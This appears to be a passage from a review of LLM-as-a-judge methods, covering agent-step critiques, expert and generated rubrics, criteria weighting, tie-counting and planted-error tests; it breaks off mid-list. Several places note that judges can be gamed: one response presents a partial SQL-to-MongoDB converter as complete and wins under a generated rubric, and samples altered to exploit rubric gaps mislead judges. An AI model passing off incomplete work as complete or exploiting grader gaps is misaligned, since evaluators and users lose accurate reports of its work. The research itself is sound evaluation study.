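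Using several general critics may also help less than it seems. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts read cancer research. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones. A second model may therefore miss much of what the first one missed.

### Right place, wrong reason

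A critique can point to a real error but explain it wrongly, which matters if a person or another model has to fix the output. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when judges criticise agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools. The agents handled customer-service requests or analysed data with code. At each step, the judge saw everything the agent had seen so far and the agent's next action. The judge reasoned about the step, wrote a short critique and then chose an error category or "none".

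The prompt told the judge to report any error, including unnecessary steps. It was not completely general, because it listed four broad categories of error to help the judge think. However, the judge wrote its critique before choosing a category, and the prompt told it not to name the category in the critique.

Three experienced data scientists rated 1,131 critiques from 225 agent runs. They could see the whole run, including what happened after the step in question. On a sample that all three rated, they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

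| Judge | Critiques | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Three-quarters of the critiques pointed to a real error, but only half also explained it correctly. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS considerably. In some false alarms, the judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step before it could see where the step led.

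Qwen3 has the best percentages, but it also raised the fewest complaints. It correctly explained only 148 errors, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS with high reasoning effort, so its slightly better precision came with lower sensitivity. The number of errors that every judge missed is unknown, because the annotators rated only the steps that a judge had flagged.

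## Writing task-specific prompts: where the criteria come from

The evaluator who writes a task-specific prompt decides what the judge checks, so the judge may never look for errors that the prompt doesn't cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates how a rubric can fail when a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked or a criterion is so loose that a wrong answer passes.

### From one sentence to a rubric for each question

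Task-specific prompts range from a single added sentence to a separate rubric for every question. For the meeting summary in the first section, an evaluator could write any of these:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| One added sentence | Focus on whether the summary is accurate and tells people what they have to do. |
| List of error types | Look for missing action items, wrong owners or deadlines, and statements the notes do not support. |
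| Rubric for all meeting summaries | Does the summary include every action item in the notes? (and further questions) |
| Rubric for this summary | Does the summary say that Priya will send the revised contract by Friday? (and further questions) |

A single sentence of task-specific criteria takes very little effort to write. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, started from a general prompt that listed qualities such as helpfulness and creativity, and added one sentence for each category of task. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. They fixed the wording before collecting any results, so they could not tune it to the test.

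A rubric for a single question leaves the judge much less to work out, but somebody has to write a new one for every question. This work makes most sense for benchmarks, which use the same questions to test many models. One benchmark of research assistants has 931 criteria for 65 questions, about 14 per question.

### Making a vague criterion checkable

Suppose the evaluator writes, "The action items are clear and complete." One judge might pass a summary that mentions the contract but leaves out the Friday deadline, and another might fail it. A "no" would also not tell anyone whether the problem was clarity or completeness. The evaluator could ask these questions instead:

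> 1. Does the summary include every action item in the notes?
> 2. Does the summary name the person responsible for each action item?
> 3. Where the notes give a deadline, does the summary give the same one?

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, recommend that each criterion have an explicit condition for passing, test only one requirement, make sense without the other criteria and contain everything the judge needs. How much a criterion must contain depends on what else the judge can see. Their judge sees only the output and one criterion, not the notes, so it would need the version of question 1 that names Priya and the contract.

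Even careful wording can influence the verdict in unintended ways. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple classifier predicted judges' verdicts better than chance from the text of the criterion alone. This may be partly because some requirements are harder to meet than others, but it is still a reason to test a criterion on outputs that should pass and outputs that should fail.

### Criteria from experts

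*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that experts wrote for 1,147 tasks. Two annotators independently read each instruction and wrote two to ten yes-or-no questions, covering even requirements that the instruction only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly visitors. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, keeping only the criteria the annotators agreed on, and a final check removed contradictions and overlaps. The annotators never saw the responses, so they could not fit the criteria to an answer they liked.

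This takes a lot of skilled work. Tkachenko and colleagues note that some datasets with expert rubrics needed hundreds of physicians or bankers.

### Criteria generated from the task

A model can do the same job in seconds by reading the task, listing what a good response would need and turning each requirement into a question. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works by giving judges two responses to each instruction and asking which was better. Each judge chose without a rubric, with a rubric it had written and with the experts' rubric. The table shows how often four of the seven judges agreed with the human preference, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

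| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The judges could evidently apply good criteria but did not come up with them. All seven scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on the same benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the experts', and the stronger GPT-5.4 scored only 60.3% with its own.

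Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary outputs. But generated rubrics may still be risky there, since Sun and colleagues found that self-written rubrics lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy on three broader benchmarks from 87.0% to 78.5%.

The generated rubrics in Zhang and colleagues' study contained only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, depending on the method, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into a MongoDB query. The experts' rubric required the response to admit that this is unrealistic, while the generated rubric required particular software libraries and a particular design. With the generated rubric, the judge preferred a response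 that presented a partial converter as complete over an honest one that explained the limits.

Showing the model earlier rubrics may help it write better ones. In *RubricRAG* (2026), retrieving expert rubrics for similar questions and using them as examples made generated medical rubrics more like the experts'. But *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports that reusing old rubrics this way does not reliably improve the new ones.

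### Missing criteria, or criteria nobody picked?

A generated rubric may lack a criterion because the model never thought of it, or because the model produced it but left it out of the final list. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tried to separate these causes in due diligence, the checks that a company makes before a major deal. They tested four tasks, each with 5 to 17 source documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria.

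GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents for candidate criteria in several ways. It read them freely, went through the contracts provision by provision, followed people and companies from one document to another, and checked each stated fact to see whether the analysis would need to reflect it. A further step added missing figures and dates to the criteria. This produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which together covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

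A program then ranked the candidates without access to the experts' rubric, and the top 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. When Karkehabadi and colleagues had a program select candidates using the rubric, 60 were enough to cover the full 87.6%. The model had therefore generated most of the criteria missing from the top 60.

They conclude that selection is the main bottleneck, but this result depends heavily on their selection method. Their program favoured candidates that closely resembled others in the pool, so it could fill the list with several versions of one requirement and drop a rare but important one. Another method might do much better, although two attempts to have a model prune the list also removed useful criteria. They used the same model to generate the candidates and to judge whether they matched the experts' criteria, and no person checked its judgements.

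Keeping all 400 or so candidates would avoid the selection problem, but each extra criterion costs money to check and gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Generating more candidates in the same way raised coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points, whereas each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of rubrics sampled for each task from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%.

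*GenRubric* (2026) treats each rubric for a task as an incomplete description of what the task requires. It trains a model to write a rubric so complete that a response written to satisfy it also does well on the other rubrics.

### Criteria from good and bad outputs

Generated rubrics often list qualities that almost every response has, such as clarity. Comparing a good output with a bad one can reveal what separates them. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two responses, one of which people preferred. A model analyses each response, quoting the passages that support its analysis, and then writes a short list of criteria that explain the difference. A judge compares the two responses again using those criteria, and the researchers discard the list if the judge picks the wrong response. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses a similar filter.

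Sun and colleagues applied this idea to about 36,600 pairs of responses and collected the criteria in a shared bank. They repeatedly returned to pairs that its criteria ranked incorrectly or correctly by only a narrow margin, and had a model write new responses that looked plausible but were worse. For each new task, a small trained model picks six criteria from the bank before the judge sees any response. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8%, almost the same as with the experts' rubrics. When the researchers asked what makes a good response instead of what separates the two responses in a pair, accuracy fell to 73.5%.

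The bank's criteria and the experts' criteria led to different results on 27% of pairs, and each set was right on about half of those. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. Using the bank's criteria led to a preference for a response that only listed suggestions, because no criterion covered whether the response had done the task. The bank's criteria also remained behind the experts' on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

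### Criteria from where solutions diverge

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also uses contrast, but without human preferences, by comparing several attempts at the same task. In its example, a user wants a column of totals added to one sheet of a workbook and the other sheets left alone. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", correct sums and no changes to other sheets. One attempt uses formulas. Another pastes in the same numbers, which will not update if the sales figures change, but the rubric gives both attempts the same score. A third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet, and the rubric does not make clear whether that counts as a change. Comparing the attempts shows that the rubric needs a criterion for whether the totals update and a clearer one for changes to other sheets.

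The full method has four steps:

1. Models make several attempts at the task.
2. A judge marks every attempt against every criterion and cites evidence.
3. Another model looks for differences that no criterion covers, and for criteria that are unfair, impossible to check or met by every attempt.
4. A further model repairs the rubric, and the judge marks the attempts again.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested it on 259 spreadsheet tasks. Their rubrics passed 29.5% of 312 wrong outputs, while a rubric that the same model wrote from the task and the original workbook passed 42.6%. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark accepted, their rubrics rejected none and the simpler rubric rejected 2.6%.

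However, this comparison provides little evidence about divergence. The researchers built the main rubrics from only one attempt per task, and the rubrics performed about as well before repair as after. The model that wrote the rubrics had also seen how an expert's finished workbook differed from the original, which is a form of reference answer.

A second experiment, with attempts from three models, is a better test. It changed 29 of the 259 rubrics. On 27 tasks where the researchers could measure the effect, the rubrics' coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. AI reviewers examined 19 of the repairs and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. They also found that the benchmark's own reference was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. Comparing attempts cannot reveal an error they all share, and one of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

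### Past failures and criteria drift

An evaluator who already has a system in use can start from its failures. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built EvalGen for this, as described in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). A person grades some outputs as good or bad and explains what is wrong with the bad ones. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the person edits them, and GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion. The tool keeps the versions that best match the person's grades.

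In a test on product descriptions, four criteria chosen by people caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic method caught 49%. Both had a false-alarm rate of 39%. In a second test, on medical records, the two methods caught the same share of bad outputs.

If there are few failures to study, a model can generate some. In Tkachenko and colleagues' method, a model writes a poor response whose faults the current rubric might not cover. A separate model criticises the response without seeing the rubric, and any relevant fault missing from the rubric becomes a new criterion.

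Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, most of them to check a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were.

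Some of these changes may fill a real gap in the criteria, but others may only lower the standard to what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the responses from their annotators, but that also excluded any criteria that only the responses would have suggested. An evaluator could write a first list of criteria without seeing outputs, then require a reason for every later change.

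The study was small, but the problem is hard to avoid. One participant was unsure whether the model could extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", a question that came up only in response to an output. More such questions can come up with a new model or a changed prompt, so evaluators cannot expect to complete the list of criteria in advance.

### Turning criteria into one verdict

The simplest rule is to fail the output if it fails any criterion, as in the meeting prompt. This treats a missing comma like a missing deadline if the rubric contains a criterion for each. Many rubrics therefore use weights. In Tkachenko and colleagues' method, a critical criterion counts 5, a major one 3 and a minor one 1. The score is

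Σ wₖvₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the criterion applies to the output and 0 if not.

Suppose the meeting rubric assigns 5 points for including every action item, 3 for correct owners and deadlines, and 3 for support from the notes. The summary fails only the first criterion, so it scores 6/11, or about 55%. If the pass mark is 50%, the summary passes even though it omits Priya's task. An evaluator who considers that task essential needs a separate rule that fails any summary omitting it, whatever its score.

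A criterion can also carry a negative weight. If revealing confidential information counts −5, the summary's score falls to 1/11, or 9%.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that checks each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge's opinion on one is less likely to affect the others. The judge can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the evaluator then has to decide whether to skip it or count it as a failure. If the judge could not assess whether the meeting summary was complete and the program skipped that criterion, the original three-part rubric would give the summary 6/6, or 100%.

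Weights can matter as much as the criteria themselves. When Sun and colleagues kept the six criteria from their bank but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%.

### When criteria conflict

Some rubrics list criteria without weights, so they can't settle which response is better when each meets different criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who asks how to get to campus. One response offers two options and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. If offering options and mentioning the cost each have a weight of 0.35, and choosing one option and being brief each have 0.15, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, the second wins by the same margin.

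Judges often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact result for every criterion and told them not to choose in such cases. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, that response met more criteria, although the prompt forbade choosing on that basis.

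Models that reasoned first broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot reveal a priority that the evaluator never stated. When the prompt gave no rule for conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those 176, its output left out the assumption behind the choice. The evaluator can prevent this by stating the weights or priorities, or by allowing the judge to leave the comparison undecided.

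Conflicting criteria also affect judges that assess one output at a time. If meeting notes contain confidential facts, no summary can satisfy both a criterion that requires every fact and one that forbids confidential information. The evaluator has to write an exception for confidential facts into the first criterion.

### When a criterion contains the answer

One of the expert criteria in Karkehabadi and colleagues' study requires the summary of a memo to give a total contract value of $43.2 million. The judge only has to look for that figure in the memo, not find it in the documents or calculate it. A criterion that states the expected fact works as a partial reference answer, so judging with it is not fully reference-free.

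Such criteria help most where the judge would get the answer wrong, as with Abigail's lease, but they have the same drawbacks as any other reference answer.

They also complicate comparisons between prompts. "Is the contract value correct?" names an error type, while "Does the memo give $43.2 million?" also supplies the answer. If the second prompt catches more errors, the improvement may come from the figure rather than the more specific question. Supplied answers could explain part of the experts' advantage in *RubricBench* on science and mathematics, but probably not on safety, where the gap was much wider and the experts' criteria mostly concerned when to refuse.

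## How much naming an error type improves its detection

Researchers measure the effect of naming an error type by giving the same judge the same outputs and changing only the prompt. In these comparisons, naming the type usually helps, but the judge catches anywhere from none to almost all of the errors that the general prompt missed. Some of the gains are partly due to how researchers count tied scores rather than to better detection.

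### A one-sentence hint

The smallest change anyone has tested is one sentence that Lail and Markham added to a general prompt. They tested it on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each example has a request and four responses, one of them better than the rest. The judge scores each response separately from 1 to 10 and gets the example right only if the best response scores higher than all the others.

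The table shows accuracy with the general prompt and then with the added sentence. In the columns marked "eight scores", the judge scored each response eight times and the researchers averaged the results.

| Category | GPT-5.4, one score | GPT-5.4, eight scores | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one score | Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 76.4% → 77.9% | 86.7% → 89.1% | 71.6% → 75.7% | 84.7% → 87.1% |
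| Relevance | 70.1% → 72.3% | 81.8% → 82.8% | 72.1% → 74.5% | 83.2% → 82.8% |
| Mathematics | 61.2% → 73.2% | 74.9% → 79.2% | 75.3% → 68.1% | 89.0% → 75.3% |
| Exact instructions | 34.0% → 32.1% | 44.7% → 48.8% | 38.1% → 44.5% | 52.9% → 59.6% |
| Safety | 87.3% → 90.6% | 92.1% → 93.2% | 84.2% → 84.7% | 88.0% → 91.9% |
| All | 71.7% → 74.7% | 81.5% → 83.6% | 72.3% → 74.1% | 82.7% → 83.4% |

Mathematics makes up a tenth of the examples but produced about two-fifths of GPT-5.4's single-score gain. The same sentence made Sonnet worse at judging mathematics, by almost 14 points when it scored each response eight times. A hint that helps one judge may harm another, even when both are strong models.

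The test also favors the hint, because each sentence matched the weakness its category was built around. Judges of safety examples, for instance, were told to look for dangerous content. Someone evaluating ordinary outputs rarely knows beforehand which kind of fault separates good from bad. The judges also had their reasoning turned off, and a judge that reasons first might gain less from the hint. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, an evaluation company, although they fixed the sentences in advance.

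### Better detection or fewer ties?

Lail and Markham count an example as a failure if the judge gives the best response and a worse one the same score, such as 8 out of 10. Anything that breaks such ties can therefore raise accuracy, even if the judge has found no new errors.

They also report how often ties occurred, which makes it possible to check. If a tie means that no response had the highest score to itself, the remaining examples are those in which the judge clearly preferred a worse response. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

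| | Right | Tied | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, general prompt | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One score, added sentence | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight scores, general prompt | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Eight scores, added sentence | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Averaging eight scores raised accuracy by almost 10 points without any change to the prompt by breaking ties, though it also made clearly wrong choices more common. With one score, the gain from the added sentence matches the fall in ties, and clearly wrong choices stayed at 7.9%. The sentence did not break ties at random, since that would have turned some of them into wrong choices, but it may only have brought out a preference the judge already had. With eight scores, few ties were left to break, and clearly wrong choices fell by 0.8 points when the sentence was added. This small drop is the best sign of better judgment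 in these results. Lail and Markham describe the effect of their techniques as "noise control, not new judgment".

A fairer way to count is to give half a point for a tie, so that breaking ties at random gains nothing on average. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) used this scoring to test eight models as judges on 885 pairs of responses. GPT-4o wrote checklists for each request using six methods. The judges worked without a checklist, with one for every pair, or with one only for pairs on which their repeated verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Some of these gains are therefore probably real, though many of the pairs were designed to mislead a judge.

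The benefits were less consistent when the judges rated 250 responses one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Using checklists more frequently brought some judges closer to the human ratings but changed little for others. Selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. The correlation between human raters was only 0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones, which made their ratings a weak standard, and a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

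Some checklists also included criteria that a good response did not need to meet. In one example, the task was to identify the programming language of a line of code. Human raters and a small Qwen model working without the checklist both gave the response full marks. One checklist item was whether the response recognised `printf` as characteristic of C, and Qwen's score fell below the human score when it used the checklist.

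An older study shows that ties can also make a task-specific prompt look worse than it is. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in answers written by GPT-4 Turbo and had the same model score the original and altered versions. They counted an unchanged score as a miss. They also made harmless edits, such as paraphrases, which should not have changed the score. The table shows how often the score changed.

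| Prompt | Long-form writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
| Names the quality to check | 17% | 26% | 25% | 57% | 4% |
| Names the quality and adds a rubric | 14% | 24% | 23% | 63% | 3% |

The general prompt appears to catch far more errors, but its scores also changed after 29% of the harmless edits. A better measure is how much more often the score changed after a planted error than after a harmless edit. For long-form writing, the difference was 14 percentage points with the general prompt and 13 when the prompt named the quality. For the other three kinds of task, it was 5 to 7 percentage points larger with the specific prompts. The comparison is rough because the harmless edits came from a mixture of tasks. Still, the specific prompts seem to have made the scores less likely to change at all,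 rather than making the judge worse at recognising errors. The rubric prompts allowed only three scores, and Doddapaneni and colleagues found that allowing five improved detection slightly.

Naming the quality helped when GPT-4 Turbo compared the two versions directly. It correctly preferred the original in 36% of long-form cases, up from 23%, and in 73% of reasoning cases, up from 65%. It also wrongly preferred one version after 29% of harmless edits, up from 26%. The model is now very old, so the size of these effects matters less than the fact that changing the scoring method reversed the result.

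### Research reports and the work behind them

The performance of more recent judges also depends on how they score. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues planted errors in the work of research agents, which search for information and write reports. They planted some errors in the final report and others in the trace, the record of the agent's reasoning, searches and results. Two annotators checked that each altered version contained the intended error and the original did not. The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if the original scored higher.

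The judge gave either one overall score or separate scores for several qualities, which the researchers averaged. They called this second method a rubric. The judge assessed either the whole work or one piece of it, meaning a passage of the report or a step in the trace. The table shows the success rate without a rubric and then with one. The trace figures cover errors in the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Whole report | One passage | Whole trace | One step |
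|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% → 14.5% | 25.4% → 34.0% | 3.6% → 0.7% | 25.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% → 39.5% | 37.6% → 45.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 34.3% → 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% → 38.0% | 34.8% → 55.3% | 22.9% → 37.1% | 56.4% → 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% → 32.5% | 23.2% → 56.9% | 25.0% → 24.1% | 55.7% → 55.4% |

Rubrics helped every judge on reports, by as much as 33.7 points. On traces, the only gain was 14 points, for GPT-5.4 judging whole traces, while Qwen3-32B lost 13 points judging single steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rubric gives the judge more to do, because the judge has to follow evidence across many steps and keep several scores consistent. Weaker judges may not be able to do this.

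The gains may not come from naming errors. With the rubric prompt for traces, the judge scores coherence, agreement with the facts, amount of information and quality of synthesis, each from 1 to 5. Without the rubric, the judge gives one score from 1 to 10 but is told to consider nearly the same four qualities, so the prompts differ mainly in the scoring.

Suppose the judge detects a small factual error and lowers one of its four ratings from 4 to 3. The average falls from 4 to 3.75, and the judge succeeds. If it has to give one overall score instead, it may reasonably still give the work 8 out of 10, and then it fails. One error planted in a report changed "admits" to "admit", which few people would consider worth a whole point.

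*Time to REFLECT* reports no tie rates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from breaking ties. Ties must have been common in some settings, because Qwen3-32B never scored the original trace higher in 140 attempts, and even random scoring would sometimes have done so. But averaging did not help most judges on traces, so it does not automatically raise the success rate. Reporting how often the altered version scored higher would help settle the question. If a rubric reduces those cases as well as the ties, the judge is probably recognising more errors.

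Judging one piece at a time improved the result in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 34 points. A small fault stands out in a single piece but has little effect on the score for a long report. The test is easier than real use because the judge receives the piece that contains the error. In practice, an evaluator would have to send every piece, which would cost more and create more chances of a false alarm.

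Some errors are also easier to see when looking at the whole work. Wang and colleagues found this for reports that drift off topic and for agents that summarise their results without identifying what is missing.

### Pass-or-fail checks

Pass-or-fail verdicts avoid the problem of ties, provided the researchers also report false alarms. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* uses pass-or-fail verdicts and reports false alarms. In its main test, an agent inspects a fictional company's cloud systems and reports security problems. The judge sees the report and a full inventory of the systems. Of the 72 reports, 24 were correct and 48 had one planted flaw each, such as a missing or invented finding.

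When the prompt asked only whether the report was correct, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that left out a finding, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75%. With six checks handwritten for each set of systems, Sonnet caught all 48 flawed reports. It caught 52% of the flawed reports with the first two checks and 74% with the first four, with each pair covering more of the planted flaws. It passed about 96% of the correct reports whether it had two, four, or six checks.

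The researchers also divided the credit for each failed report among the checks it failed. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a joint result among participants by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Here the participants are the checks, and a report fails if it fails any one of them. In each order, only the first failed check changes the verdict. Each failed check is equally likely to come first, so they share the credit equally, with two failed checks getting half each. If a report fails only one check, that check gets all the credit, because the report would pass without it.

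One flawed report omitted the fact that an account called datalake01 was not logging who accessed its data. It failed only one check:

> Does the report flag that diagnostic logging is disabled on datalake01?

Without this check, the judge would have passed the report, even though the inventory it was given listed logging as off. The judge could read the inventory but used it only when the check called for it.

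These gains are probably close to the most that naming can achieve, because the person who wrote the checks knew which security problems the reports had to cover, and many checks contain the answer. The study's tests on two public datasets, SummEdits and RAGTruth, are more typical. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and the part of RAGTruth used here contains news summaries and answers based on retrieved passages. Human annotators had labelled each text as faithful to its source or not. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset without seeing any particular text, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten.

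| Checks | SummEdits: sensitivity | SummEdits: false alarms | RAGTruth: sensitivity | RAGTruth: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 8.9% | 88.1% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 13.7% | 92.5% | 22.5% |
| 6 | 80.8% | 20.5% | 96.2% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 23.3% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

The judge caught more errors with every checklist than without one, but most of the checklists achieved this by making it stricter. On SummEdits, balanced accuracy fell from about 84% without checks to 80% with ten. On RAGTruth, it rose from 84% to 85% with three checks but fell to 68% with ten. Both datasets test only whether the text is faithful to its source. The judge probably knew what kind of error to look for without a checklist, so the checks added little. In the security reports, by contrast, the general prompt never mentioned missing findings.

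### When naming an error helps

Naming an error helps most when the judge would otherwise not look for it and the prompt specifies exactly what to check. A question about one account's logging meets both conditions, but a request to consider the "amount of information" leaves the judge to decide what is missing. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose judges gained much more from the experts' criteria than from their own. A large gain from one well-chosen check is therefore little evidence of what a longer list of vague checks would do.

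The judge must also be able to carry out the check. In *Time to REFLECT*, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the benefit of rubrics mainly for the stronger judges and on reports. But Sonnet's lower accuracy in mathematics shows that a capable model can respond badly to a particular instruction. Evaluators should therefore test each new criterion with the judge that will use it.

Finally, the judge needs to see the evidence. One altered report in *Time to REFLECT* had two citation numbers swapped, so each claim pointed to the wrong source. A judge told to check that every citation supports its claim cannot do so reliably without seeing the sources. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that source passages helped a judge find more errors and definitions did not.

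The question about action items in the meeting prompt meets all three conditions. To answer it, the judge has to compare two short lists, which is easy for a current model, and it has both lists. If the evaluator left out the notes, the same question would be useless, because nothing in the summary suggests that Priya has anything to do.

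## Errors the criteria did not anticipate

A judge with a task-specific prompt can miss unanticipated errors even when it has the knowledge and evidence to recognise them.

### Three causes of a miss

In the meeting example, Dana's salary could get past the judge in three ways. The judge may never compare "managers only" in the notes with the people who will read the summary, because none of the questions require it. It may detect the conflict but have no category for it. Or it may mention the leak in an explanation and still answer PASS, because the prompt bases the verdict only on the three answers.

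If the judge does not look for errors outside the criteria, the prompt has to tell it to. If the judge has no category for the error, the evaluator can add one, such as "any other serious problem". If the judge notes the error but the note does not affect the verdict, the evaluator has to change the rule that produces the verdict, because neither a better model nor a longer rubric will help. The verdict is PASS in all three cases, so the evaluator has to read the judge's notes to tell them apart.

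General prompts do not guarantee that the judge looks for unanticipated errors either. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Sonnet failed to notice missing findings. Even when the judge notes an error, the verdict may not reflect it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests judges on mathematics by real students, and in two of the cases it analyses, the judge names the student's key error but still gives too many marks.

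A list of criteria can also narrow what the judge looks at. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), rubrics made judges more accurate on ordinary samples but less accurate on samples altered to mislead them, including some that exploited gaps in the criteria. Chen and colleagues say this happens because the list also lets the judge ignore everything that isn't on it.

According to one proof, for any fixed, finite set of criteria there is some standard of quality with which the rubric's scores have no correlation. If a client cares only about confidentiality, for example, scores for completeness and deadlines may be unrelated to how well an output meets the client's need. The proof shows that such standards exist, but experiments are needed to find out how often evaluators encounter them.

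### Three levels of detail in medical rubrics

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, first tested how much detail a rubric needs. They used MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They dropped pairs whose correct answer made sense only to someone who had read a particular study, which left 490. Three models then graded every answer with three rubrics:

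- The generic rubric has 12 criteria, the same for every question. One of them requires the response to be medically accurate.
- OpenRubrics, a model trained to write rubrics, produced about 8 criteria per question. Its instructions ask for universal principles, so the criteria name few facts.
- RubricHub, another method, produced about 29 criteria per question, most of which name a specific fact.

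The researchers measured how well each rubric separated the two answers with the paired AUROC. If the correct answer scores higher in W of N pairs and the two answers tie in T pairs, then

AUROC = (W + T/2) / N

Guessing gives 0.5, and a judge that always scores the correct answer higher gets 1.

| Grader | Generic | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
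| Llama 3 70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

Specific facts in the criteria helped the weaker graders most, because they could check for a stated fact without already knowing it. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the generic rubric, so writing new criteria for every question does not help if those criteria leave out the facts.

GPT-4.1's small overall gain from RubricHub came entirely from the hardest pairs, where its AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.792. The generic rubric did better on the easy pairs (0.933 against 0.907) and the medium pairs (0.863 against 0.798). When the grader probably knew the answer, a plain instruction to check accuracy worked at least as well as a list of facts.

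To see which criteria mattered, the researchers removed the fact-checking ones from the RubricHub rubrics for the hardest pairs. GPT-4.1's AUROC fell to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

The test favors RubricHub, which was given most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from, so its criteria worked as partial reference answers. On the hardest pairs, a small model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well.

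### Planted errors that left the score unchanged

An evaluator rarely has an abstract that contains the answer. Farrow and colleagues therefore planted errors in answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and graded them with the benchmarks' own rubrics. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own tasks. LiveMedBench uses clinical cases from the internet. The procedure had five steps:

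1. OpenAI's o3 model answered each question.
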